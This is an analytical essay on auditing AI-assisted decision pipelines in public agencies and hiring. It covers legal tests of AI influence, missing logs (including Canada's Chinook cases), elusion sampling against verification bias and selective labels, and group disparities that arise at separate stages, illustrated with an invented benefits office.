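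California has two sets of rules with different thresholds. Its civil rights regulations on employment, in force since October 2025, apply to a computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates" human decision-making. The automated-decision rules in its privacy regulations, which gave businesses until January 2027 to comply, apply only to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. These rules do not apply if a person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An auditor can test these conditions by checking which documents reviewers open, how long they spend on them and how often they override the output.

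Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions. The threshold was lower than the word "substantial" suggests. The output had to assist in making the decision and be capable of changing the outcome, but nobody had to show that it had changed the outcome. In August 2025, after failing to agree on a rewrite, legislators postponed the law's start date to 30 June 2026. The 2024 wording is worth checking against the current statute before relying on it.

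*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether older discrimination laws apply to a company that sells hiring software. The plaintiff says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs by employers that used Workday's software. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024 a federal judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because the complaint described software that took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. In May 2025 the judge allowed him to pursue an age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

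Two job applicants sued Eightfold in California in January 2026, in a case that resembles OQ's complaint about SCHUFA. They argue that the company's scores and profiles of candidates are consumer reports under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so applicants should be able to see them and dispute errors. The Act covers reports used or expected to be used as "a factor" in deciding whether someone is eligible for a job. If the court accepts that Eightfold produces such reports, the applicants won't have to prove that employers relied on them heavily.

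The rules differ most on a ranking that a reviewer considers seriously and sometimes departs from:

| Rule | Influence required | Would it cover such a ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, after SCHUFA | The recipient "draws strongly" on the output | Only if departures are rare |
| EU AI Act, with the draft guidelines | None measured; intended use decides | Yes, for a listed use that involves profiling |
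| Title VII, after *Teal* | The practice causes a disparity | Possibly, if the ranking causes one |
| New York City | Sole, heaviest or overruling criterion | Only if it meets one of these |
| California privacy rules | Replaces or substantially replaces human judgment | No |
| California employment rules | "Facilitates" a decision | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 text | Assists, and could alter the outcome | Yes |
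| Fair Credit Reporting Act | "A factor" in eligibility | Yes, if the output is a consumer report |

### Broad tests and narrow tests

The best argument for a broad test is that organisations can design their systems to avoid a narrow one. A company can split a system into components, set a weight just below the threshold, or add a reviewer who has two minutes per case. A narrow test is also hard for an affected person to use. An applicant cannot know whether an employer gave a score 30% or 40% of the weight, and may not know that a score exists.

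Almost any software can "facilitate" a decision, including a search box or a spreadsheet sorted by date. If all of it carries the same duties, agencies will spend money documenting harmless tools and have less left for checking the dangerous ones. California's privacy rules exempt a business from certain duties if it gives human reviewers the time and authority to disagree. A broad test that imposed those duties regardless could also remove this incentive to take human review seriously.

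Under SCHUFA, whether a score counts as a decision depends on how others use it, which the credit agency producing it may not control. One bank might follow the score almost automatically while another gives it little weight, so the same calculation could be a decision at the first bank but not at the second. The Court still had a good reason to put duties on the agency, since only the agency could explain the score. But the agency would need information from its clients to know when those duties apply.

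The case for a broad test is strongest where an AI stage removes people from consideration. Their outcome is already settled, so it makes no sense to ask how heavily a later reviewer relied on the score. When the system only ranks or summarises cases, a reviewer could still reach a different conclusion, so it is more reasonable to require evidence that the system influenced the decision. But the organisation using the system usually holds that evidence. If the law requires proof of influence but doesn't require anyone to measure it, an agency that never checks how its officers use a summary is in a safer legal position than one that does.

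## What case files and system logs leave out

An agency that wants to measure its AI system's influence will usually start with its existing records. Most agencies keep these to justify individual decisions, so they cover who applied, what evidence the person sent, what the officer decided and why. Even if every file is complete, an auditor may be unable to tell what the AI system did. Some of the missing information, such as the order of a list, doesn't belong to any single case, and some existed only while it was on an officer's screen.

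Two claims from the invented benefits office show what goes missing.

### The claim in 1,004th place

In March, the model ranks a claim 1,004th. Officers review only the top 1,000, so the office pays this one without a check. The claim contains an error, and the office overpays the claimant for eight months before asking for the money back. She wants to know why nobody checked her claim at the start.

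The claimant's file contains the form, her documents and an entry showing that the office paid. Like the file for any unreviewed claim, it doesn't show whether the claim went without an officer's review because of a low score, an exemption or missing data.

The auditor then asks the data team for the claimant's score. The system rescores open claims every night and overwrites the old scores. The claimant's score was 0.61 in March but is now 0.34, because she has since sent in a new payslip. The team could try to recalculate the March score, but they have retrained the model twice and nobody recorded which version ran that month or what the cut-off was. Even if the auditor recovered the 0.61, it would not show how many places short of a review the claimant had fallen.

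An auditor could answer that from the full March list. The list might also show that five of the claims above hers were duplicates the office should have removed. Without them, her claim would have been 999th, and an officer would have opened it. No single claimant's file could show this, however carefully the office kept it.

### The claim in third place

Another claim is ranked third in the same month. An officer reviews it on the first morning and reduces the award, writing that the bank statements show two payments the claimant had not declared as income. The AI summary at the top of the file mentions the payments but omits the claimant's letter, also in the file, explaining that a friend was repaying a loan.

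This file names the officer and gives the date, the decision and the reasons. It does not show that the claim was third on the list, which may have made the officer read the bank statements more suspiciously. To look into that, an auditor would need the claim's rank and the rest of the list as they were when the officer opened the claim. The list from the end of the day would not be enough, because the list changes as officers finish claims.

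The original summary is gone too, because the system writes a new one whenever someone adds a document and keeps only the latest. When the claimant appeals, she sends the letter again, and the new summary mentions it. An auditor who reads that version could wrongly conclude that the officer saw the explanation and ignored it, a mistake that would be less likely if there were no summary at all.

It is hard to tell from the officer's reasons whether the score or the summary influenced her. She wrote them after deciding, to justify the decision to the claimant, and the form had no question about either. She mentioned neither, which could mean that she ignored them or that she relied on them and didn't think it worth mentioning.

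The company that supplies the summaries may still have the original text in its own log. But that log uses the company's request numbers instead of claim numbers. The auditor can't match the summaries by time either, because the company's system wrote all 1,000 in one overnight batch. A claim number in both the benefits office's log and the company's would have been enough to find the summary. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), a study of the social network's recommendation system, describes research by Singh, Cobbe and Norval on "decision provenance", the tracing of how data flows into and out of decisions across technical and organisational boundaries.

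### Chinook

The main Canadian court cases about missing working records concern Chinook, a tool that visa officers began using in 2018. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a Microsoft Excel tool that displays information from the department's official case system and has no AI or built-in decision-making algorithms. The department runs its analytics and automation systems separately. Chinook is still relevant here because it prepared the view of a case that an officer worked from, and officers then deleted that view.

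Balakrishnan (2021), in *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns*, used court documents to describe how the Chinook tool worked. Chinook pulled details such as age, marital status and purpose of visit into a spreadsheet covering many applicants. Assistants could add short summaries of an applicant's finances or travel history. Officers could set up alerts for keywords they associated with high or low risk, and another part of the tool suggested wording for refusals.

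The department told officers to delete the spreadsheets every day. Officers copied their reasons and any risk indicators into the official system, but not their working notes. Chinook also did not track whether the officer who made the decision had opened the full file. A department official told a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the department does not delete officers' determinations or their rationale. This is consistent with the daily deletions, because the lost material predated the officer's decision.

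For privacy reasons, the department did not want to create a new database of personal information, and it would have had to redact each spreadsheet heavily before showing it to any one applicant. That is a fair objection to keeping whole spreadsheets, but the department could have saved each applicant's row separately.

The missing records also made it hard to check whether Chinook affected refusals. The refusal rate for study permits rose from 34% in 2018 to 40% in 2019 and 53% in 2020, and a lawyer in one of the cases blamed Chinook. These figures don't show whether Chinook caused the increase, because the rate had already been rising slowly and the pandemic disrupted applications in 2020. Use of the tool was optional, so comparing officers who used it with those who didn't would have been more informative. But the department's witness could not confirm how many officers used it or which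 version they had.

### How the Federal Court treated the gap

The question first came up in a judgment in *Ocran v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2022), a Federal Court case brought by a Ghanaian woman after an officer refused her a study permit. The government asked the Court to decide whether the official record was deficient without the spreadsheets. Christian (2022), in *Canada Study Permit Litigation*, called *Ocran* a test case through which the department sought judicial approval for Chinook. The judge declined to rule on the spreadsheets because the applicant had not complained about the record. He left the issue for a case with a real dispute about it and dismissed her application on other grounds.

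In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), an applicant who wanted to start an elevator business argued that AI had produced the refusal of his work permit. The judge accepted that the decision "had input assembled by artificial intelligence" but found this irrelevant, since an officer had made the decision and the Court's task was to judge whether it was fair and reasonable. The judge was mistaken in describing Chinook, the tool involved, as AI. Prehar, in *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools*, notes that nobody had briefed the Court on how the tool worked and that the government had not rebutted the applicant's claims about it.

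Other rulings in 2023 show what an applicant has to prove. In *Raja*, the applicant lost because he had no evidence connecting Chinook to a flaw in his own case. The applicants in *Safarian* and *Khosravi* won because the officers' reasons, which included stock phrases, did not deal properly with the facts. The judge in *Khosravi* did not know whether Chinook had caused the problem, but warned that a decision may well be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer "a truncated vision of the application". Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, conclude from these cases that a challenger must link the tool to a specific error, not just object to it in general.

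In *Mehrara v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), an Iranian applicant and her son argued that the Court could not review their refusals without the deleted working notes, risk indicators and spreadsheet. Justice Battista held that the record was complete in this case. He treated the working notes as temporary reminders that the final reasons had replaced. The official system showed "N/A" for risk indicators and held everything else that had been in the spreadsheet. He still set the refusals aside because the officer had not explained her doubts about a detailed study plan.

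The judge added that the record might not be complete in other cases, particularly those with risk indicators, and that deleting the material daily "may not reflect best practice". Risk indicators are also where data mining could affect what an officer saw in Chinook. An expert affidavit described a separate tool that scans applications for patterns drawn from past cases with bad outcomes, such as misrepresentation. He found evidence of a firewall and an anti-bias process between that tool's findings and the indicators in Chinook.

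Under these rulings, applicants need evidence that the tool caused an error, but the department deletes some of the material that could provide it. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* says *Mehrara* entitles an individual to know "not much at all" about such technology.

The Federal Court's answer was reasonable for the case before it. A judge can compare the evidence with the officer's reasons and notice if the reasons don't mention an important document. This worked for Mehrara. It works less well if the reasons look adequate but the officer would have decided differently after reading the whole file. A court reviewing one refusal may be able to accept that limitation, but an auditor trying to measure a tool's influence needs to detect those cases too.

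### What the standards and the law ask for

Researchers have proposed broader kinds of record. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct which artifacts, configurations and decisions produced a system's behaviour at a given time. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) sets a wider requirement, which includes how people created the system and for what purpose. In the benefits office, that would include a record of why the policy team exempted claims under £50 a month.

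Cobbe, Lee and Singh proposed a related idea, reviewability, in 2021. They treat automated decision-making as a process that begins before the decision and continues after it. They break the process into technical and organisational parts, and the organisation works out which records each part needs. For a pipeline, this works better than a file about the final decision, because the selection stage gets its own records.

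*From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), a paper on software engineering, points out that tracing an action does not show whether it was justified. Even a perfect log cannot show whether an officer would have spotted the error in the 1,004th claim.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, though most systems will not face this duty until December 2027 at the earliest. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* explains that the logs should let regulators verify that a system operated in line with its intended purpose and obligations. The article sets out what the logs are for, but it lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those logs must cover the period of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.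 Because the input data is required only for matches, the logs would not help an auditor look for people the system missed.

The Act generally requires organisations to keep the logs for at least six months. If the benefits office kept them for only that long, it would have deleted the March log two months before it asked the claimant ranked 1,004th to repay the money.

A technical standard for AI system logging could fill in the missing detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been working on one, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. An agency that wants to cite it in a contract should check its current status and name the version.

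### A minimum log

For a pipeline like the benefits office's, seven kinds of record would close most of the gaps:

| What to log | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One case number, shared by the agency and its suppliers | Which records concern the same claim? |
| Every case that enters a stage, and how it left | Why did no officer see this claim? |
| The score and its date, the model version, any prompt, and the cut-off | What did the system calculate at the time, and how close was the claim to selection? |
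| The case's rank and the rest of the list when an officer opens it | What was ahead of this claim, and what else was waiting? |
| The exact summary on the screen, and the documents it drew on | What did the officer read, and what was missing from it? |
| The documents the officer opened, and when | Did the officer look beyond the summary? |
| The decision, the reasons, and whether the officer used or rejected the AI output | Does the officer think the output mattered? |

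The last record is the weakest evidence, because people often can't tell what influenced them. It is still more useful than reasons that never mention the tool, and it makes departures from the AI output easier to count.

The entries also have to make sense to someone who wasn't there. In another Canadian study permit case, the Federal Court quoted an officer's note that read "Integrated search noted, 4x". Nothing in the decision, the full notes or the official record explained what it meant.

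Storage is a minor cost for an office of this size. A month's 10,000 scores and 1,000 summaries would need a few megabytes. Saving the whole list every time an officer opens a claim could produce a million rows a month, but the office could save only the changes. Storage would cost much more for a hospital that kept a copy of every scan its software processed, or a job site that saved every page of search results.

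Privacy is a more serious concern. Each month, the log would record risk scores for 9,000 claims that no officer had examined. If officers could look up old scores, a claimant might later face suspicion because of a score that nobody had checked. The office can reduce that risk by keeping the log away from officers, storing case numbers instead of names, and deleting entries once the time for appeals and audits has passed. Saving the list as case numbers and ranks would also avoid much of the redaction problem that Canada's immigration department described.

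Recording which documents officers open, and when, amounts to monitoring staff. For *Accountability Capture*, Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 practitioners and found evidence of employees resisting record-keeping that organisations had introduced for accountability. They argue that such records also change how people work. An officer who knows that managers count opened documents may open them all without reading them. The log would then look better but be less useful to an auditor.

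There is a case for treating document views differently from the other logged fields. The office could log them for a few weeks at a time, tell officers in advance, and bar managers from using the data to assess individuals. These records would be enough to show whether officers usually open the documents behind a summary, but not whether the officer who reduced the third claimant's award had opened the letter about the loan.

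## Checking the cases the system did not select

With a complete log, an auditor could see which 9,000 claims the benefits office left unselected in a month, and why, but not how many of them contained errors. The selected claims contained 300 errors, so selection recall could be anywhere from 3%, if every unselected claim contains an error, to 100%, if none does. Someone has to check some of the unselected claims to narrow that range.

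### Verification bias and selective labels

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when patients with a positive test result are more likely than others to get the definitive check, such as a biopsy. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer:

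| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity (the medical term for recall) appears to be 91%. But three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so most of the cancers the scan missed were not counted.

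Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction, which applies the cancer rate among each group's biopsied patients to the whole group. That gives 100 × 50/75 = 67 cancers among patients with abnormal scans and 400 × 5/40 = 50 among those with normal scans. The corrected sensitivity is 67 out of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors chose those 40 patients because they also had worrying symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, and the correction would overstate the number of missed cancers. The correction is also unstable when the numbers are small. The corrected sensitivity would have been 87% if the 40 biopsies had found one cancer, and 77% if they had found two.

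Machine-learning researchers call a closely related problem selective labels. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their main example. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for a hearing only if the judge releases them. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the same problem at a company that made small loans. When a loan officer had approved a loan that a model would have refused, the repayment records showed which of them was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment record to check.

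Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which uses differences in leniency between judges. The analyst starts with the defendants released by a lenient judge, because the outcomes of most of that judge's cases are known. The analyst then removes the defendants the algorithm rates riskiest until the release rate matches a stricter judge's, and compares how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court with the number for the stricter judge. The benefits office can't use this method because it has no lenient reviewers and applies one cut-off to all claims.

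Reweighting the reviewed cases to resemble the unreviewed ones doesn't work either. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two conditions for a precise estimate. The recorded data must account for which cases were selected, and every kind of case must have had some chance of selection. The benefits office meets the first condition, because the score and the exemptions determine selection, but fails the second, because a claim below the cut-off has no chance of review. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely a reasonable assumption where humans do the selecting, since they never pick the cases that look obvious to them.

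### Drawing the sample

A random sample gives every unselected claim a known chance of a check. For the benefits office, the procedure is:

1. List every claim that no officer reviewed, including exempt claims and those with a default score. There are 9,000.
2. Draw 900 of them at random.
3. Mix them with selected claims and have officers check them all, without showing the scores or any other sign of which claims the model picked.
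4. Divide the number of errors by the number of claims checked. This is the elusion rate, the share of unselected cases that should have been selected.
5. Multiply the elusion rate by 9,000 to estimate how many errors the selection stage missed.
6. Calculate recall from that estimate and the errors in the selected claims.

Hiding the model's score matters because an officer who knows that the model did not select a claim may expect to find nothing wrong with it. The AI summaries also need to be hidden, or written for every claim, because a missing summary would show that the model did not select that claim.

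If S is the number of errors in the selected claims, N the number of unselected claims and e the elusion rate, then

recall = S / (S + N × e)

Suppose the 900 claims contain 20 errors and the officers find all of them. The elusion rate is 2.2%, which implies 200 missed errors and a recall of 300/500, or 60%. Another random sample could have given a different count. The 95% interval for the elusion rate runs from about 1.4% to 3.4%, which means between 130 and 307 missed errors and a recall between 49% and 70%. This recall range is much narrower than 3% to 100%, but still too wide to detect a small improvement in the model.

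### Sampling more heavily near the cut-off

The auditor can often get a narrower range from the same number of checks by checking more claims just below the cut-off, where errors are probably more common than at the bottom of the list, and using weights to correct for the imbalance. Webber (2012) explains in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* that dividing a collection in this way improves the estimate if the rate differs between the parts.

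Suppose the auditor checks 300 of the 1,500 unselected claims with the highest scores and finds 35 errors. Each checked claim represents five, so the estimate for this group is 175 errors. The auditor also checks 600 of the other 7,500 claims and finds two errors. Each of these claims represents 12.5, so the estimate for this group is 25. The total is still 200, but the interval is narrower:

| Claims checked | Errors found | Missed errors (95% interval) | Recall (95% interval) |
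|---|---|---|---|
| 900 at random | 20 | 200 (130–307) | 60% (49–70%) |
| 300 near the cut-off, 600 elsewhere | 35 and 2 | 200 (149–290) | 60% (51–67%) |
| 600 near the cut-off, 300 elsewhere | 70 and 1 | 200 (159–322) | 60% (48–65%) |

In the last row, the auditor has moved too many checks away from the low-scoring claims. With only 300 checks among these 7,500 claims, each error found represents 25, and the upper limit is higher than with the simple random sample. Low-scoring claims also need a reasonable number of checks because a type of error the model had never learned to recognise would be among them.

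### What finding no errors proves

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians therefore use a "rule of three": after n checks with no errors, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n.

If the benefits office checked 900 unselected claims and found no errors, the elusion rate would probably be below 0.33%. That means at most 30 missed errors and a recall of at least 91%. If it checked only 100 and found none, the limit would be 3%, or 270 missed errors, and recall could be as low as 53%.

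An office that reports only its best estimate would claim 100% recall in both cases. Webber points out that this gives people who evaluate their own systems a perverse incentive to take small samples. At the benefits office's true elusion rate, a sample of 30 claims would have about an even chance of containing no errors.

Cronin and Vickers discuss a 2004 study of a cervical cancer test in 435 participants that reported a sensitivity of 100% after correcting for verification bias. The study had found no missed cases, but a single one would have cut the corrected sensitivity to 70%.

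An office can also overestimate recall by checking repeatedly and stopping once the result looks good enough. For example, an office that wants 80% recall might keep lowering the cut-off until a sample suggests it has reached that level. Some samples will overstate recall by chance, and the office is likely to stop on one of those. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, prove this for a simple case in which every document is relevant and the target is 50%. With a sample of ten documents, true recall at the stopping point averages about 45%. They propose stopping rules that allow for repeated checks. A simpler safeguard is to draw a fresh sample after fixing the cut-off.

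### Why a low elusion rate can mislead

The rarer a problem is, the less an elusion rate alone shows about how well a system detects it. An elusion rate of 2.2% means that 97.8% of the unselected claims are sound, yet this system misses 40% of the errors. Only 5% of all claims contain errors, so even if the office had selected claims at random, about 95% of the rest would have been sound.

A study of chest X-rays in Greater Manchester shows how large this effect can be. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran an AI system in shadow mode at seven hospital trusts. The system detects up to 124 kinds of finding, and the hospitals had to decide which of them should move an X-ray up the queue. The study compared three sets of findings:

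| Findings that trigger priority | X-rays prioritised | Sensitivity | Negative predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10.80% | 90.80% | 99.90% |
| 32 (the set chosen) | 21.64% | 95.87% | 99.95% |
| 41 | 37.92% | 97.27% | 99.96% |

Negative predictive value is the share of unprioritised X-rays that show no cancer, or 100% minus the elusion rate. Between the first row and the last, the share of cancers missed falls from 9.20% to 2.73%, but the negative predictive value rises by only 0.06 percentage points. A system that prioritised X-rays at random would have a negative predictive value of about 99%, because the study assumes that 1% of the X-rays show a detectable cancer.

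The 99.95% is also a calculation, not a result of checking unprioritised X-rays. Bramley and colleagues took 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors and assumed that 138 showed cancer. They then applied the 95.87% sensitivity they had measured in a separate group of 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer. That left six missed cancers among roughly 10,800 unprioritised X-rays. The study describes these figures as indicative.

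The sensitivity is based on 1,282 patients whose original X-ray reports had all noted an abnormality that needed follow-up. If a radiologist had overlooked a tumour, the patient was left out, so the study can't show whether the AI system would have caught it. Bramley and colleagues reasoned that moving such an X-ray up the queue would not have changed the patient's care. That is reasonable for a queue in which radiologists still read every X-ray, but it would not justify leaving the low-priority X-rays unread.

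### Elusion tests in lawsuits

Most experience with elusion tests comes from the law. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents that the other side has properly requested. There may be millions of documents to search, so lawyers use keyword searches or machine learning to choose which ones to read. The other side then wants to know whether the unselected documents include any that it requested.

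In 2018 the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether a drug company, Mallinckrodt, should review a random sample of the documents that matched none of the agreed keywords, as its opponents wanted. Mallinckrodt objected that this would be expensive and burdensome. In its *Order Establishing Production Protocol for Electronically Stored Information* (2018), the court sided with the opponents. It noted that the company had offered no evidence of the cost and that the amounts at stake were very large. Under the protocol, the company would hand over any relevant documents in the sample, and the two sides would then discuss whether to change the keywords.

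The protocol called for 95% confidence and a 2% margin of error, which a sample of 2,399 documents can provide. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on that number among lawyers. The margin is 2% only in the worst case, where half the documents are relevant, and it shrinks when few are. But in a set of 4 million unread documents, even an error of a tenth of a percentage point is 4,000 documents.

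A test of only the unread documents misses the mistakes of people who read the rest. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates this with an invented collection of 5 million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and 750,000 as irrelevant, and never see the other 4 million. A sample suggests that 80,000 of the unread documents are relevant, which puts recall at 76%. But samples of the documents they read show that 25,000 of those marked relevant were not, and that 300,000 of those marked irrelevant were relevant. Recall is then 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

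The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and the reviewers in the example make unusually many mistakes. But real reviews can show similar gaps. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) reports recall estimates as high as 94% from the elusion test alone where sampling all three groups gave 65%. ACEDS also cites a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which an elusion test gave 100% recall, while a blinded expert's review of a random sample from the whole collection gave 64%.

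In the benefits office the gap is much smaller, because officers catch 90% of the errors they see. An auditor who counted only the 270 errors the officers found and the 200 in unselected claims would put the recall of the whole pipeline at 57%. Including the 30 errors that officers missed in the selected claims gives the correct figure of 54%.

Courts disagree about how much a party must test and disclose. In April 2025, the judge in a case about insulin prices rejected a plan to sample only the unread documents and ordered a sample of the whole collection. But in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (2026), a court refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates for a review that used generative AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026), LinkedIn had already disclosed what the agreed protocol required, and its opponents had not identified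 a specific deficiency. A deficiency is hard to identify without the estimates. Settling the matter in advance is easier. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, both sides agreed beforehand to share their elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can’t Compel What You Didn’t Negotiate* (2026). A public agency could likewise write the test into its contract with a supplier.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long audited a random sample of tax returns alongside those it selects for suspected errors. These research audits, which go through a return almost line by line, made up about 2% of audits for the 2014 tax year. Because the sample is random, it shows how much tax people underreport on returns that the IRS would not normally audit.

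Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used 71,878 research audits to investigate a racial disparity in ordinary audits. They first measured the disparity from about 148 million returns and 780,000 ordinary audits. The IRS does not record race, so they estimated it from names and neighbourhoods, and used two methods whose errors should run in opposite directions. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

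The disparity in audit rates was also large among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment for workers on low and middle incomes. One possible explanation was that Black claimants underreported more tax. Ordinary audits could not settle this, since they cover only the returns the IRS chose. Elzayn and colleagues used the research audits to divide claimants into ten groups by how much tax they had underreported. They estimated that the IRS audited Black claimants at a higher rate within every group.

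They then used the research audits to simulate other ways of choosing returns. The IRS would have audited Black claimants at a lower rate than others if it had picked the claimants who underreported the most tax in total, but at a higher rate if it had looked only for overclaimed credits. The largest underreporting came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The IRS says its main programme for auditing these claimants looks for overclaimed credits. Much of the disparity therefore came from a policy choice about which errors to look for, though the design of the prediction model seems to have added to it.

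The IRS commissioner later confirmed the findings and promised changes, according to CSSP, an advocacy group. Without the random audits, researchers could still have measured the disparity but would have struggled to explain it.

### Reserving capacity for random checks

A one-off sample goes out of date when the model or the claims change. An agency can avoid this by permanently reserving some of its review capacity for random cases, as the IRS does. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions also mixes random referrals with referrals from its advances model.

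If the benefits office reserved 75 of its 1,000 monthly reviews for randomly chosen unselected claims, it would check 900 of them in a year. Officers would no longer review the 75 selected claims with the lowest scores. If 15% of those contain errors, officers would find about ten fewer errors there each month and one or two more among the random claims. Overall, the office would find roughly nine fewer errors a month than the 270 it finds now. However, it would learn how many errors it misses, and could retrain the model on claims the model had not selected.

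The strongest objection is that random checks burden people nobody suspects. In the benefits office's sample, 880 of the 900 claimants had done nothing wrong. The burden can be serious. Elzayn and colleagues note that the IRS typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during an audit, and that audits can discourage people from claiming benefits they are entitled to.

The ordinary system burdens innocent people too, since 700 of the 1,000 claimants it selects each month have no serious error. A random check at least spreads the burden evenly, and it can reveal that the model has been selecting one group disproportionately without good reason. But that doesn't help a claimant who can't pay the rent while the office completes the check.

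The office can reduce the harm by paying the claim first and checking it afterwards, and by using documents it already holds before asking for more. However, a lighter check may find fewer errors. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better test for positive cases than for negative ones makes a diagnostic tool look more accurate than it is. For example, if officers interviewed selected claimants but only read the files of unselected ones, they would miss errors among the unselected claims that only an interview could reveal, and would underestimate the elusion rate.

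One compromise is to check all 900 files on paper and fully review a random 100 of them, which would show roughly how many errors the paper check misses. How far an agency should go depends on how a full check affects the person. Few people would object to an officer reading a file a second time, but a hospital could hardly justify taking biopsies from randomly chosen patients with normal scans.

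## Finding group disparities stage by stage

Random checks of unselected claims also let an auditor compare how a pipeline treats different groups. The auditor has to compare outcomes at each stage as well as across the whole pipeline, because the figures from one stage may not show what happened at another.

Suppose the invented benefits office serves two groups of claimants, A and B. Each group sends in 5,000 claims a month, 250 of them with a serious error. The AI system selects 600 claims from A and 400 from B. Suppose also that, in both groups, officers wrongly penalise the claimant in 10% of the correct claims they review.

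| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All correct claims | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Selected for review | 600 | 400 |
| Selected, with a serious error | 150 | 150 |
| Selected, but correct | 450 | 250 |
| Correct claims that officers penalise | 45 | 25 |

An audit of the officers' decisions alone would find parity, because officers penalise about 10% of the correct claimants they see from each group. Across the whole pipeline, however, they penalise 45 of the 4,750 correct claimants in A and 25 of the 4,750 in B, a rate 1.8 times as high in A. The whole gap comes from selection, which sends officers 9.5% of A's correct claims but only 5.3% of B's. Auditors also found a disparity at the selection stage of Dutch checks on student grants.

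This is an unwarranted disparity, meaning that people in different groups were treated differently although their cases were alike in the respect that matters. Here, that means their claims were correct. The 600 and 400 selections alone would not prove an unwarranted disparity, since a group with more errors should get more reviews.

Comparing recall between groups, a common test of the model, would also miss the problem. Recall is 60% in both groups because the system selects 150 of the 250 faulty claims in each. But recall counts only faulty claims, so it leaves out the harm to people whose correct claims are needlessly reviewed.

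Now suppose that officers wrongly penalise 18% of the correct claims they review in B, and still 10% in A. They then wrongly penalise 45 people in each group, and an auditor who compared only the final totals would report no disparity. Yet 200 more people with correct claims were investigated in A than in B, and those investigated in B were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly penalised. The totals match because the two unfair stages offset each other. In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the US Supreme Court rejected a balanced final result as a defence to discrimination at an earlier stage.

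To fill in such a table, the office needs to know which group each claimant belongs to. Many agencies don't record this, so an auditor may have to estimate it, as in the study of American tax audits.

The office also needs to know how many unselected claims were correct, which takes relatively few random checks. A sample of 900 unselected claims would include about 440 from A. If 10 of those contained errors, the estimate for A would be 100 missed errors, with a 95% interval from 55 to 182. Recall in A could then be between 45% and 73%, which is too wide a range for a useful comparison with B. But the share of A's correct claims that the system selected would be between 9.4% and 9.6%, because a difference of a hundred errors would barely change the total of about 4,750 correct claims.

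### Why fair stages can add up to an unfair pipeline

Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, worked out when fairness carries over from one stage to the next. They used a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people in every group have the same chance of a good outcome. For a hiring process with an interview stage, a qualified person's chance is

Pr(hired | qualified) = Pr(interviewed | qualified) × Pr(hired | interviewed, qualified)

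If both terms on the right are equal across groups, so is the result. This holds only if "qualified" means the same thing at both stages, and often it doesn't. If the people who choose whom to interview judge applicants by their résumés, someone who would do the job well but never had help writing a résumé counts as unqualified at that stage. Each stage can then meet its own standard of equal opportunity while good candidates from one group still have a lower chance of a job. The benefits office had a similar mismatch, because its selection stage was fair to people with faulty claims and its officers were fair to people with correct ones.

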